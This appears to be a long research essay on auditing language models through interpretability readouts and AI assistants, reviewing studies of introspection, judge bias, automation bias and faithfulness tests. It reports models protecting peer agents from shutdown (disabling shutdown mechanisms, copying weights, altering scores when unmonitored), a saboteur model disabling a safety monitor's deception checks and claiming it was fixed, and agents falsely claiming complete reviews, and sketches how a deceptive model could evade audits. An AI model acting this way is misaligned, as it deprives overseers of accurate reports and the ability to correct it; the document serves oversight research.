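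Even a model's report that a concept was injected may be less specific than it seems. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt, not a direct change to the activations, pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available outside Anthropic.

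They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the representation of the input before any layer had processed it did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

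What a model reports about itself also depends on how its developer trained it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections in Gemma 3 27B to components that produce "no" by default and others that suppress this "no" when they register a disturbance. The model lacked this ability before its later training, but that training also seems to limit the ability, perhaps by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection at one injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

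Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials. A "no" from the unaltered model lowers the chance that a concept was injected only from 50% to 47%, so it provides almost no information. A "no" from the altered model lowers that chance to 28%.

### The model as teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose making the model being studied an active participant. In *agentic interpretability*, the model explains itself over a long conversation, tracks what the user understands, and adapts its explanations accordingly. The researchers hope this could teach people concepts that models have and humans lack.

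Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that asking a model to explain itself in conversation relies on its cooperation and may miss important behaviour, so methods that inspect a model without its help may be better for deception audits. A model that tracks what the auditor knows can correct misunderstandings, but it could also use that knowledge to choose an explanation the auditor will accept. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest having the model write a final report that people can compare and criticise, but auditors would still be relying on the same model's account.

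For models that might be deceptive, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter the model's internals while it explained what was changing, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with whatever the interventions revealed. The introspection results suggest a problem with this hypothetical example. Current models miss most injections and misdescribe many of those they notice, so an honest model would also often contradict the evidence.

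### Whether a verbaliser is more honest than its source

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Claude Opus 4.6 whether a transcript came from an evaluation, but the answer would be useful only if the model was honest. They argue that a verbaliser "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because its training rewards it for encoding the activation comprehensively.

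Part of this argument is convincing. The reward depends on the rebuilt activation, not on what anyone concludes about the target. The verbaliser also gets very little information about its situation. Its fixed prompt calls it a "meticulous AI researcher" and instructs it to describe a vector from a language model, but doesn't name the model or mention an audit. To protect the target, it would have to infer from the vector alone that there was something to protect.

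The weak step is the inference that a comprehensive explanation is an honest one. Training penalises a verbaliser for omitting information only if including it would have improved the reconstruction of the activation. Denamganaï found that making one claim in an explanation false moved the reconstructed activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. If the reconstruction was already 40 degrees off, a shift of that size would increase the squared error by about 0.3%. A verbaliser could therefore describe everything about a response except its purpose and lose almost no reward. It could also include the purpose but write it in a private code.

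Whether it would do so depends on what it inherits from the target. It starts with the target's weights, including whatever disposes the target to conceal, and training is unlikely to remove a habit that it doesn't penalize. Zhang and Turner's sentence about Carthage disappeared because it took up scarce space in the description. That pressure wouldn't remove a habit of leaving things out, because omissions take up no space.

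The auditing game is some evidence that a model's concealment does not carry over to a verbaliser copied from it. The target model had learned to hide its motive from users, but the verbaliser still named the motive. However, the target learned to hide it in conversations, and describing vectors is a very different task. If a model hid its goal in every task, its copy might hide it too.

Building the verbaliser from a checkpoint that predates the suspected goal would reduce this risk, but the older checkpoint might also lack the knowledge that let Haiku 3.5's verbaliser recognise the Oxford paper.

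This defence of the verbaliser does not cover the assistant that searches the verbaliser's readouts and writes the report. If the model under audit is that assistant, no reconstruction reward applies to what it writes.

### The case for an outside assistant

An outside model is unlikely to share the target's unusual goals and has no obvious stake in what happens to it. Qwen's low scores suggest that it would read another model's activations badly, but it can read text. An auditor could therefore have a copy of the target put the activations into words and have an outside model do everything after that. The main objection is that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

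Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but accuracy mattered more than the company. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and designs were different.

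Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for recent models that judged which of two responses was better. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the actual number of judges. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers.

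| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding two leading models from other developers to the first therefore provides less than half a judge's worth of new information. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. But models' errors also correlate outside grading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between older GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

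A weaker model can be a more independent check. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. A vote among GPT, Claude and Grok was still slightly more accurate than a vote among all eleven models on RewardBench, but it was less accurate on a set of safety judgements (68% against 71%).

These benchmarks don't involve activations, and they measure mistakes in general, not a tendency to excuse another model. An outside assistant could still lack the target's particular loyalties, even if it shares the target's tendency to accept plausible explanations. If Claude and GPT give an auditor the same reading, that is somewhat stronger evidence than one reading alone, but much weaker than two independent readings.

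### Self-preference in model judges

Favouritism affects only audits of the assistant itself or related models, whereas a shared mistake can affect the audit of any target. In most research on favouritism, models grade answers, including some of their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many early studies confused bias with quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be judging correctly.

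*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a model and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it seems to come from each model's preference for its own kind of answer. An auditor who hides the target's identity from the assistant would therefore remove little of the bias.

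Other measurements of self-preference are less consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured themselves, nine were biased against themselves and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges merely prefer text they find predictable. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained clear for programming problems but nearly disappeared for health questions.

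Two tests come closer to an audit. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used leading models to grade unsafe responses, including those from their own families, and found no strong pattern of leniency. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Haiku 4.5 did, but the effect for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

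Anthropic's result is reassuring about labels, but a test that changes only the label will miss any self-preference that comes from the content, as most of it did with the medical answers. Readouts from a retrained copy may be especially hard to judge fairly, because the assistant could find their reasoning natural for the same reasons the target did.

### Models that protect other models

A judge that falsifies a result to save another model is a bigger worry than one with a mild preference for its own style. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model scored the agent's work against a benchmark, and a low score meant shutdown. The researchers had chosen work that deserved a low score.

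All eight models showed some protective behaviour, although nobody had asked for it. They introduced errors into their responses, disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied the other agent's weights to another server. Some altered the scores they gave only when they thought nobody was monitoring them. Dawn Song, who led the research, explains in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they read during the task.

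*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In a variant with four models, the replicators replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the person about as much as they protected the agent. This points more to a general reluctance to harm a colleague than to loyalty among AI systems, but either motive would inflate the score an auditor receives.

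The effect was stronger when the records described the other agent as cooperative. Auditors can withhold such records from an assistant and avoid mentioning what will happen to the target, although an assistant that reads thousands of transcripts may infer this information anyway. They can also read the assistant's reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

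### An audit of three overt saboteurs

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own audit would catch a model that was working against the company. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work and instructed it to sabotage that work and plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and fine-tuned models on what was left. They also trained one of the three saboteur models on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over the company's safety violations.

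When one saboteur had to fix a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that should detect deception and self-preservation return nothing, then reported that the monitor was working again.

An automated auditing agent tested the three saboteurs and two benign models using about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to examine the results, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

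The agent's report and scores identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always noted sabotage by the other two when summarising individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when combining thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. Bowman found this sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The researchers think the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

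The saboteurs had not been trained to evade an audit. The agent could read their scratchpads and start a reply for them to continue, and both methods produced admissions. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these methods might fail on a saboteur that had acquired its goal in a more realistic way. A model that recognised the audit could behave well until it was sure it was in real use. It could also limit itself to poor work that looked like honest mistakes, which an auditor could detect only by comparing its performance across many tasks. The researchers have not seen their agents make such comparisons effectively.

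In the auditing game with Haiku 3.5, the target had learned to conceal, and agents with a verbaliser usually failed to find its motive.

The January test also used the same auditing agent on all five models, and nobody had trained that agent to sabotage anything, so the result doesn't show how an audit would go if the assistant shared the target's goal. One of the benign models did give a clearly false and misleading report when its task was to monitor another system. Researchers could test the problem directly by having each saboteur write audit reports on itself and on a benign model, then comparing them with the ordinary agent's reports.

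## How well human auditors catch a wrong summary

Samuel Bowman read transcripts himself and caught two saboteurs that Anthropic's auditing agent had missed. Nobody can read activations that way, so an auditor working from a model's internals depends much more on noticing that a report is wrong.

People often fail to notice when a machine is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The idea comes from research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. Parasuraman and Manzey brought that work together in 2010 and attributed the bias to limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Over-reliance* is the broader term for trusting an aid more than its accuracy justifies.

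*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two errors people make when they rely on an aid. They follow its advice when it is wrong, or they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For an auditor, this means accepting a false claim in the summary or failing to look for what the summary leaves out. Scepticism about what the summary says protects only against the first error.

### Accepting a false claim

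Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating a language model's output. Half received the original advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%.

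After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the gap on the cases with faulty advice may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer, with links to its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

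Whether physicians abandoned a correct answer depended heavily on whether they thought the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. But this result should worry an auditor who hopes that citations will expose a bad report, especially since Yoo's reviewers gave high marks for correctness to many reports that cited evidence from the wrong passage.

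In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each. Every question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time, and the researchers varied what accompanied that answer. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
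| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the low figures in the last column. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people answer correctly in both cases, but most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't.

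Participants were also right more often when a wrong explanation contradicted itself (30.3% of the time) than when it was consistent (16.7%). Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. About 70% of responses to the contradictory explanations still agreed with the wrong answer. An assistant that turns conflicting readouts into a coherent summary would remove this clue.

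In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with about 72 people in each of ten conditions. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help, even if they were also shown its low confidence or warned that its output could be misleading.

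People who saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations did better. They were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% without help. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. In a later round with more practised workers, the quotations no longer helped, and adding verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were without help.

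Giving people more time to check may not help them catch wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. This made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

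The researchers suggest that participants became more confident in a conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim behind it. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that a quoted readout exists could easily trust the interpretation more. Participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, no better than ten people who did the research without AI (73%), although that group was too small for a precise comparison.

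In an earlier experiment with 192 people, half read arguments for both possible answers before questioning a chatbot. This improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and found no significant gain overall. Jain and colleagues also tried opposing arguments, which neither helped nor harmed.

### Missing what the summary leaves out

There is less evidence on whether people notice omissions. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

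Physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's team caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes. This is some evidence against the usual argument, which *For the record* also makes, that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But a doctor knows what a reply to a patient should contain and can read the patient's message in a minute, whereas an auditor has no such standard for an account of activations, and the source may run to millions of words.

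Summaries can also discourage people from looking further. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out critical details. It is less clear how often such gaps lead to bad decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found only a small effect, but it used another language model as the reader and left the effect on human readers an open question.

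An auditor might ask a second model whether anything is missing from a summary. Fox and colleagues tested this with medical notes from which they had removed a known fact. Their model judges scored the incomplete note below the complete one only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They scored notes with added or altered content below the originals 79% to 94% of the time. The judges did better on incomplete notes when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still flagged only 25% to 37% of those notes.

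People can recognise an omission when something points to it. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool that picks out important sentences in a patient's record that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital admissions, and each summary had an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions that at least one of them confirmed. The tool learned which details matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, but auditors have no comparable archive of good reports on activations.

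### Reading about a model's "thoughts"

None of these experiments involved activations, and there are reasons to expect auditors of internal evidence to do worse, the most basic being that they can't read the raw material. Sources helped in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues because people could open a web page and understand it. An auditor who follows a citation in an interpretability report finds a readout, which may itself be a language model's interpretation. None of these studies measured how much sources would help in that case.

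Auditors also lack an everyday sense of which claims about a model are plausible. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues argue in *Co-audit* that people check a human's summary with some idea of the author's motives and usual mistakes, and that AI makes different mistakes. In medicine, knowledge of the subject can make up for this. Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial note-taking tools had included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, which any doctor would know was impossible. Errors about a model's internal state are rarely so obvious. This is a reasonable argument rather than a measured result.

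The remaining worry is that human-sounding text about a model's "thoughts" will persuade people that they understand the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They showed 80 graduates the written reasoning of two models on simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Experience with AI made no clear difference. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

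The task was unusual, since the influential sentence could be filler such as "let me break this down step by step". That is partly why the task is relevant, because readers look for an explanation in the content while the model may depend on something else. In a separate study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Neither study tested readouts, so the claim that readouts are especially persuasive is an extrapolation.

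### What spot checks can find

An auditor who can't check everything may check a random sample. Suppose a report makes 400 claims and 5% of them, or 20, are wrong. If the auditor checks 20 claims at random, the chance of finding no error is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The exact chance that a sample of 20 claims contains no wrong ones is about 35%, because the auditor wouldn't check the same claim twice. The auditor would have to check almost 60 claims to bring that chance below 5%. A clean sample of 20 is weak reassurance, because it would still occur about 5% of the time if 14% of the report's claims were wrong.

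This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 30% of them, roughly the rate among Biro's physicians, the chance of finding none rises to $0.985^{20}$, or about 74%. Random checks also give every claim the same chance of selection, so if the audit depends on a single claim, such as that the model planned to deceive a user, a sample of 20 will include it only 5% of the time. Auditors should always check such claims and keep random checks for estimating the overall error rate.

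Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that these checks cannot reveal an omission, even if the auditor verifies all 400 claims, because missing information leaves no text to inspect.

The auditor can instead sample the evidence and check whether the report accounts for it. But if ten of 10,000 readouts matter, an auditor who reads 200 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

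### Whether the auditor would do better alone

However, an auditor without an assistant would read far less. In the example above, an unaided auditor with time for 200 readouts would have the same 18% chance of finding anything relevant. An assistant that left out half of the relevant readouts would still pass on five. METR's investigators found it hard to check their AI analysts' work, but they could not have read all the transcripts themselves.

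Some of the experiments support this reply. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they gave up. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises research in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, although the size of the benefit varied and some studies had a substantial risk of bias.

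The reply is convincing about finding evidence, but much less so about judging it. An auditor who has read 200 of 10,000 readouts knows that most of the evidence is unread, whereas one with a clean report may believe that the assistant has covered everything and become more confident than the evidence allows. The results of Jain and colleagues suggest having the assistant find the relevant evidence and the auditor read it without seeing the assistant's verdict.

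It may also help to have auditors decide before they see the assistant's view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, though, the physicians committed to an answer first and still abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the assistant's mistake.

If only the assistant has read the evidence, an auditor also can't form a view of it before opening the report. But for the few claims that matter most, the auditor can read the underlying readouts and write down an interpretation first. For 491 and 492, the auditor would go through the readouts token by token and decide whether they showed a plan to deceive the user, before seeing which word the assistant had chosen.

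## How to test such an interface for faithfulness

Auditors miss many errors in finished reports, so somebody should measure how often an interface produces them before anyone relies on it. The basic method is to run the assistant repeatedly on the same case, changing one thing between runs, and compare the reports. What to change depends on which failure is being tested for.

| Failure | What changes | What stays fixed | What counts as failure | Status |
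|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Whether the evidence contains a planted finding | The request and all other evidence | The finding is missing from the report | Run on coding agents' file reviews; a proposal for readouts |
| Lack of support | The readouts | The transcript and the request | The report cites the readouts, but its conclusion doesn't depend on them | Run |
| Confabulation | The wording of the question | The activations | The answer follows the wording or accepts a false premise | Rewording run in small tests; deliberately false premises a proposal |
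| Slant | Who benefits from a mild report | The evidence | The report's severity follows the stakes | Partly run on model judges; a proposal for audit reports |
| Shared identity | Which model acts as the assistant | The evidence and the request | The assistant misses more about itself or a relative than other findings would predict | Run on activation oracles; a proposal for report writers |

An assistant's reports vary even when nothing has changed. Testers should therefore run each version several times and count only differences between versions that are larger than those between runs of the same version.

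### Planting a finding

To test whether an assistant would report that a target model had recognised a test, a tester can add a few readouts describing that recognition to thousands of genuine ones that don't mention it, then ask for the usual report. The score is the share of planted findings that appear in the report with their qualifications intact. The tester also runs the assistant on sets of readouts with nothing planted and counts how often it reports such a finding.

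Without those clean sets, an assistant could get a perfect score by always raising the alarm. Rosu and Wang (2026) saw something similar in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked well, but they still had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms low.

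Adding text to the readouts tests only the search and the summary. Training a flaw into the target, as in AuditBench, tests the whole chain, but if the flaw goes unreported, the tester has to find out which step missed it.

The most careful test of this kind used ordinary files instead of readouts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to do five reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted one to four defects in each set of files. Beforehand, they listed every file and line needed to recognise each defect. They confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary.

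The researchers used tool logs to determine which files the agents had read, and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fit in their context. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR's investigators relied on, did this in 56 of its 59 incomplete reviews.

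Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The skipped files probably explain most of this difference, but an auditor who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent opened every file. The logs also show which defects the agent never saw and which it saw but left out of its report. A log of retrieved readouts would allow the same check on an auditing assistant.

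The share of the evidence that a report mentions is simpler to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the report is adequate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 coding agents' reports with their logs and found that an average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The share left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later had to change the agent's code. Most of what a report leaves out is unimportant, so testers have to decide in advance which findings matter.

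Graders should write down their criteria. Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade the importance of medical details. Without a rubric, one pair's agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair with a written rubric reached 0.66.

### Removing or replacing the evidence

To test for evidential support, the tester removes the readouts, as in Karvonen and colleagues' transcript-only baseline, or swaps them, as in Yoo's shuffled evidence. A stronger test, so far only proposed for audit reports, would edit the readouts to support the opposite conclusion. The tester measures how often the conclusion changes and, where the answer is known, whether the assistant is more accurate with the right readouts.

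An assistant can be faithful even if its conclusion stays the same whatever the readouts show, because the transcript may be enough to settle the question. An assistant that reports this has described its evidence correctly, but it fails if it presents the readouts as support.

The same approach works one step earlier. Running a verbaliser without the target's activations exposes answers that come from the verbaliser's own knowledge, a problem that Li and colleagues demonstrated. Dingeto's flip test with an independent reconstructor can similarly check individual claims in a description.

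Removing evidence cleanly is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from medical notes, a panel of models approved only 71 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Readouts are likely to be at least as repetitive, since neighbouring activations encode nearly the same text. If a tester deletes one readout and the conclusion stays the same, the assistant may have relied on its neighbour. The tester has to remove every readout that contains the finding, then check that none remains.

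### Rewording the question

For an activation oracle, the tester keeps the activations fixed and asks the same question in several wordings, with any options in both orders. Any follow-up questions should be fixed too, because an explanation given in conversation depends on the path the conversation takes, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* notes.

*Committed Before Reasoning* adds two controls that any such test should include. Its target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The researcher decided that a usable question should get about 10 of 16 right, then first tried each wording on activations that included the stated answer. Only the question that named both options passed. If a wording fails even when the activations include the answer, its failure on other activations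 is no evidence that they lack the information.

The other control was to ask the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and philosophy. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases, so "drive" was its default and only "walk" carried much information. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses just before the target gave its recommendation, which is more interesting given this default, though the sample is small. An auditor who asks whether a model is being honest or deceptive needs to know which word the oracle gives by default when there is nothing to detect.

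A leading question assumes something false. For example, the tester could ask for the secret word of a model that has none, or for the name of a user's employer when the text never mentions one. An oracle that supplies an answer has confabulated. The tester should treat vague replies as a separate failure, as Bauer and colleagues do, because otherwise an oracle could pass by saying almost nothing.

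### Reversing the stakes

To measure slant, the tester keeps the evidence fixed and changes what will happen to the target after the report. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models that judged whether 1,520 responses were safe. They added one sentence to the judge's instructions, stating that the evaluated model would be retrained or permanently shut down if it scored low, or that it would be deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

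The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging ambiguous responses that should have counted as unsafe. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe with no stakes and 23.3% when high scores meant deployment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading an assistant's reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. However, the threat of shutdown lowered the share it marked unsafe by only 2.3 percentage points, and its answers involved some randomness. All three judges are weak by current standards.

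In every condition, a lenient verdict was good for the model under evaluation. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a judge that protects other models from one that becomes cautious about condemning anything when its verdict has consequences. A full reversal would include a condition in which a lenient verdict harms the model under evaluation. For example, the assistant might read that the developer keeps models with a documented flaw for research and deletes the rest.

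The tester would then compare the shares of damaging and reassuring findings lost under each condition. An assistant that protects the target would be milder when flaws lead to deletion and harsher when they prevent it, while one that is only reluctant to condemn would be milder in both conditions. Both this version and the whole test for reports on internal evidence are proposals.

### Changing the assistant

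If an assistant does badly when auditing its own model, it may favour the model, share its blind spots or be a poor auditor. Separating these explanations requires comparing it with at least one other assistant. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* had a good design for this. Oracles trained on a Taboo player with the same secret word named that word 59 percentage points less often than one trained on the original model. Training on a player with a different secret word lowered the rate by 23 points, so sharing the word accounts for the remaining 36.

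For assistants that write reports, the tester could have two models each audit both themselves and the other. Let $m_{ij}$ be the share of damaging findings about model $j$ that assistant $i$ misses. Then

$$\text{own-model effect} = (m_{AA}-m_{AB})-(m_{BA}-m_{BB})$$

Suppose assistant A misses 30% of the findings about itself and 20% of those about assistant B, while B misses 25% of the findings about A and 15% of those about itself. Both assistants miss 10 percentage points more of the findings about A, so those findings are harder and A's higher miss rate on itself is not evidence of favouritism. If the assistants did do relatively worse on themselves, the test would not show whether the cause was a preference or a blind spot. Nobody has published this test for reports on activations.

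Changing only the apparent author takes less work than changing the assistant, and it isolates the effect of the label. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that this effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use, where a lenient monitor does the most damage. But a label test can't detect a shared blind spot, so it should be combined with a test that changes the assistant.

### Bazzani and Mossing's tests of a verbaliser

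Even an assistant that passes all these tests may be summarising bad readouts. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published a set of tests for the verbaliser itself, based on tasks that resemble an audit but have known answers. The target model was Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the judging.

| Test | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays | Accuracy in identifying the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language |
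| Misleading hint | 438 mistakes caused by a hint and 438 with another cause | AUROC for telling them apart |
| Silent fabrication | Conversations from 62 impossible clerical tasks in which the target invented a result | Share of descriptions that clearly indicate an invention |

The latent-knowledge test excludes texts that give the answer away. It works only on a target that can't reliably infer the answer from the text. Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions under nearly all of 32 wordings, but Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the answers from the text much more accurately, so a verbaliser would have little to add. Auditors of a strong model would need to find other information that it holds but can't report.

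For the hint test, the target answered each question five times with the hint and five times without. Bazzani and Mossing kept only questions on which the target was consistent at least four times out of five, and matched the two groups by difficulty. The correct labels therefore came from the target's behaviour rather than from anyone's interpretation of its activations. The judge read one description along with 48 labelled examples from other questions.

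The fabrication test used tasks that the target couldn't complete because required information was missing. The researchers kept the tasks in which the target reliably made up the missing value without saying so. They sampled 48 descriptions of each invented passage and counted those that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for signs of fabrication. The false alarm rate on honest transcripts was only about 1%. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something about fabrication, but not that the target knew it was being untruthful, since a verbaliser might recognise invented data by itself. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare verbalisers.

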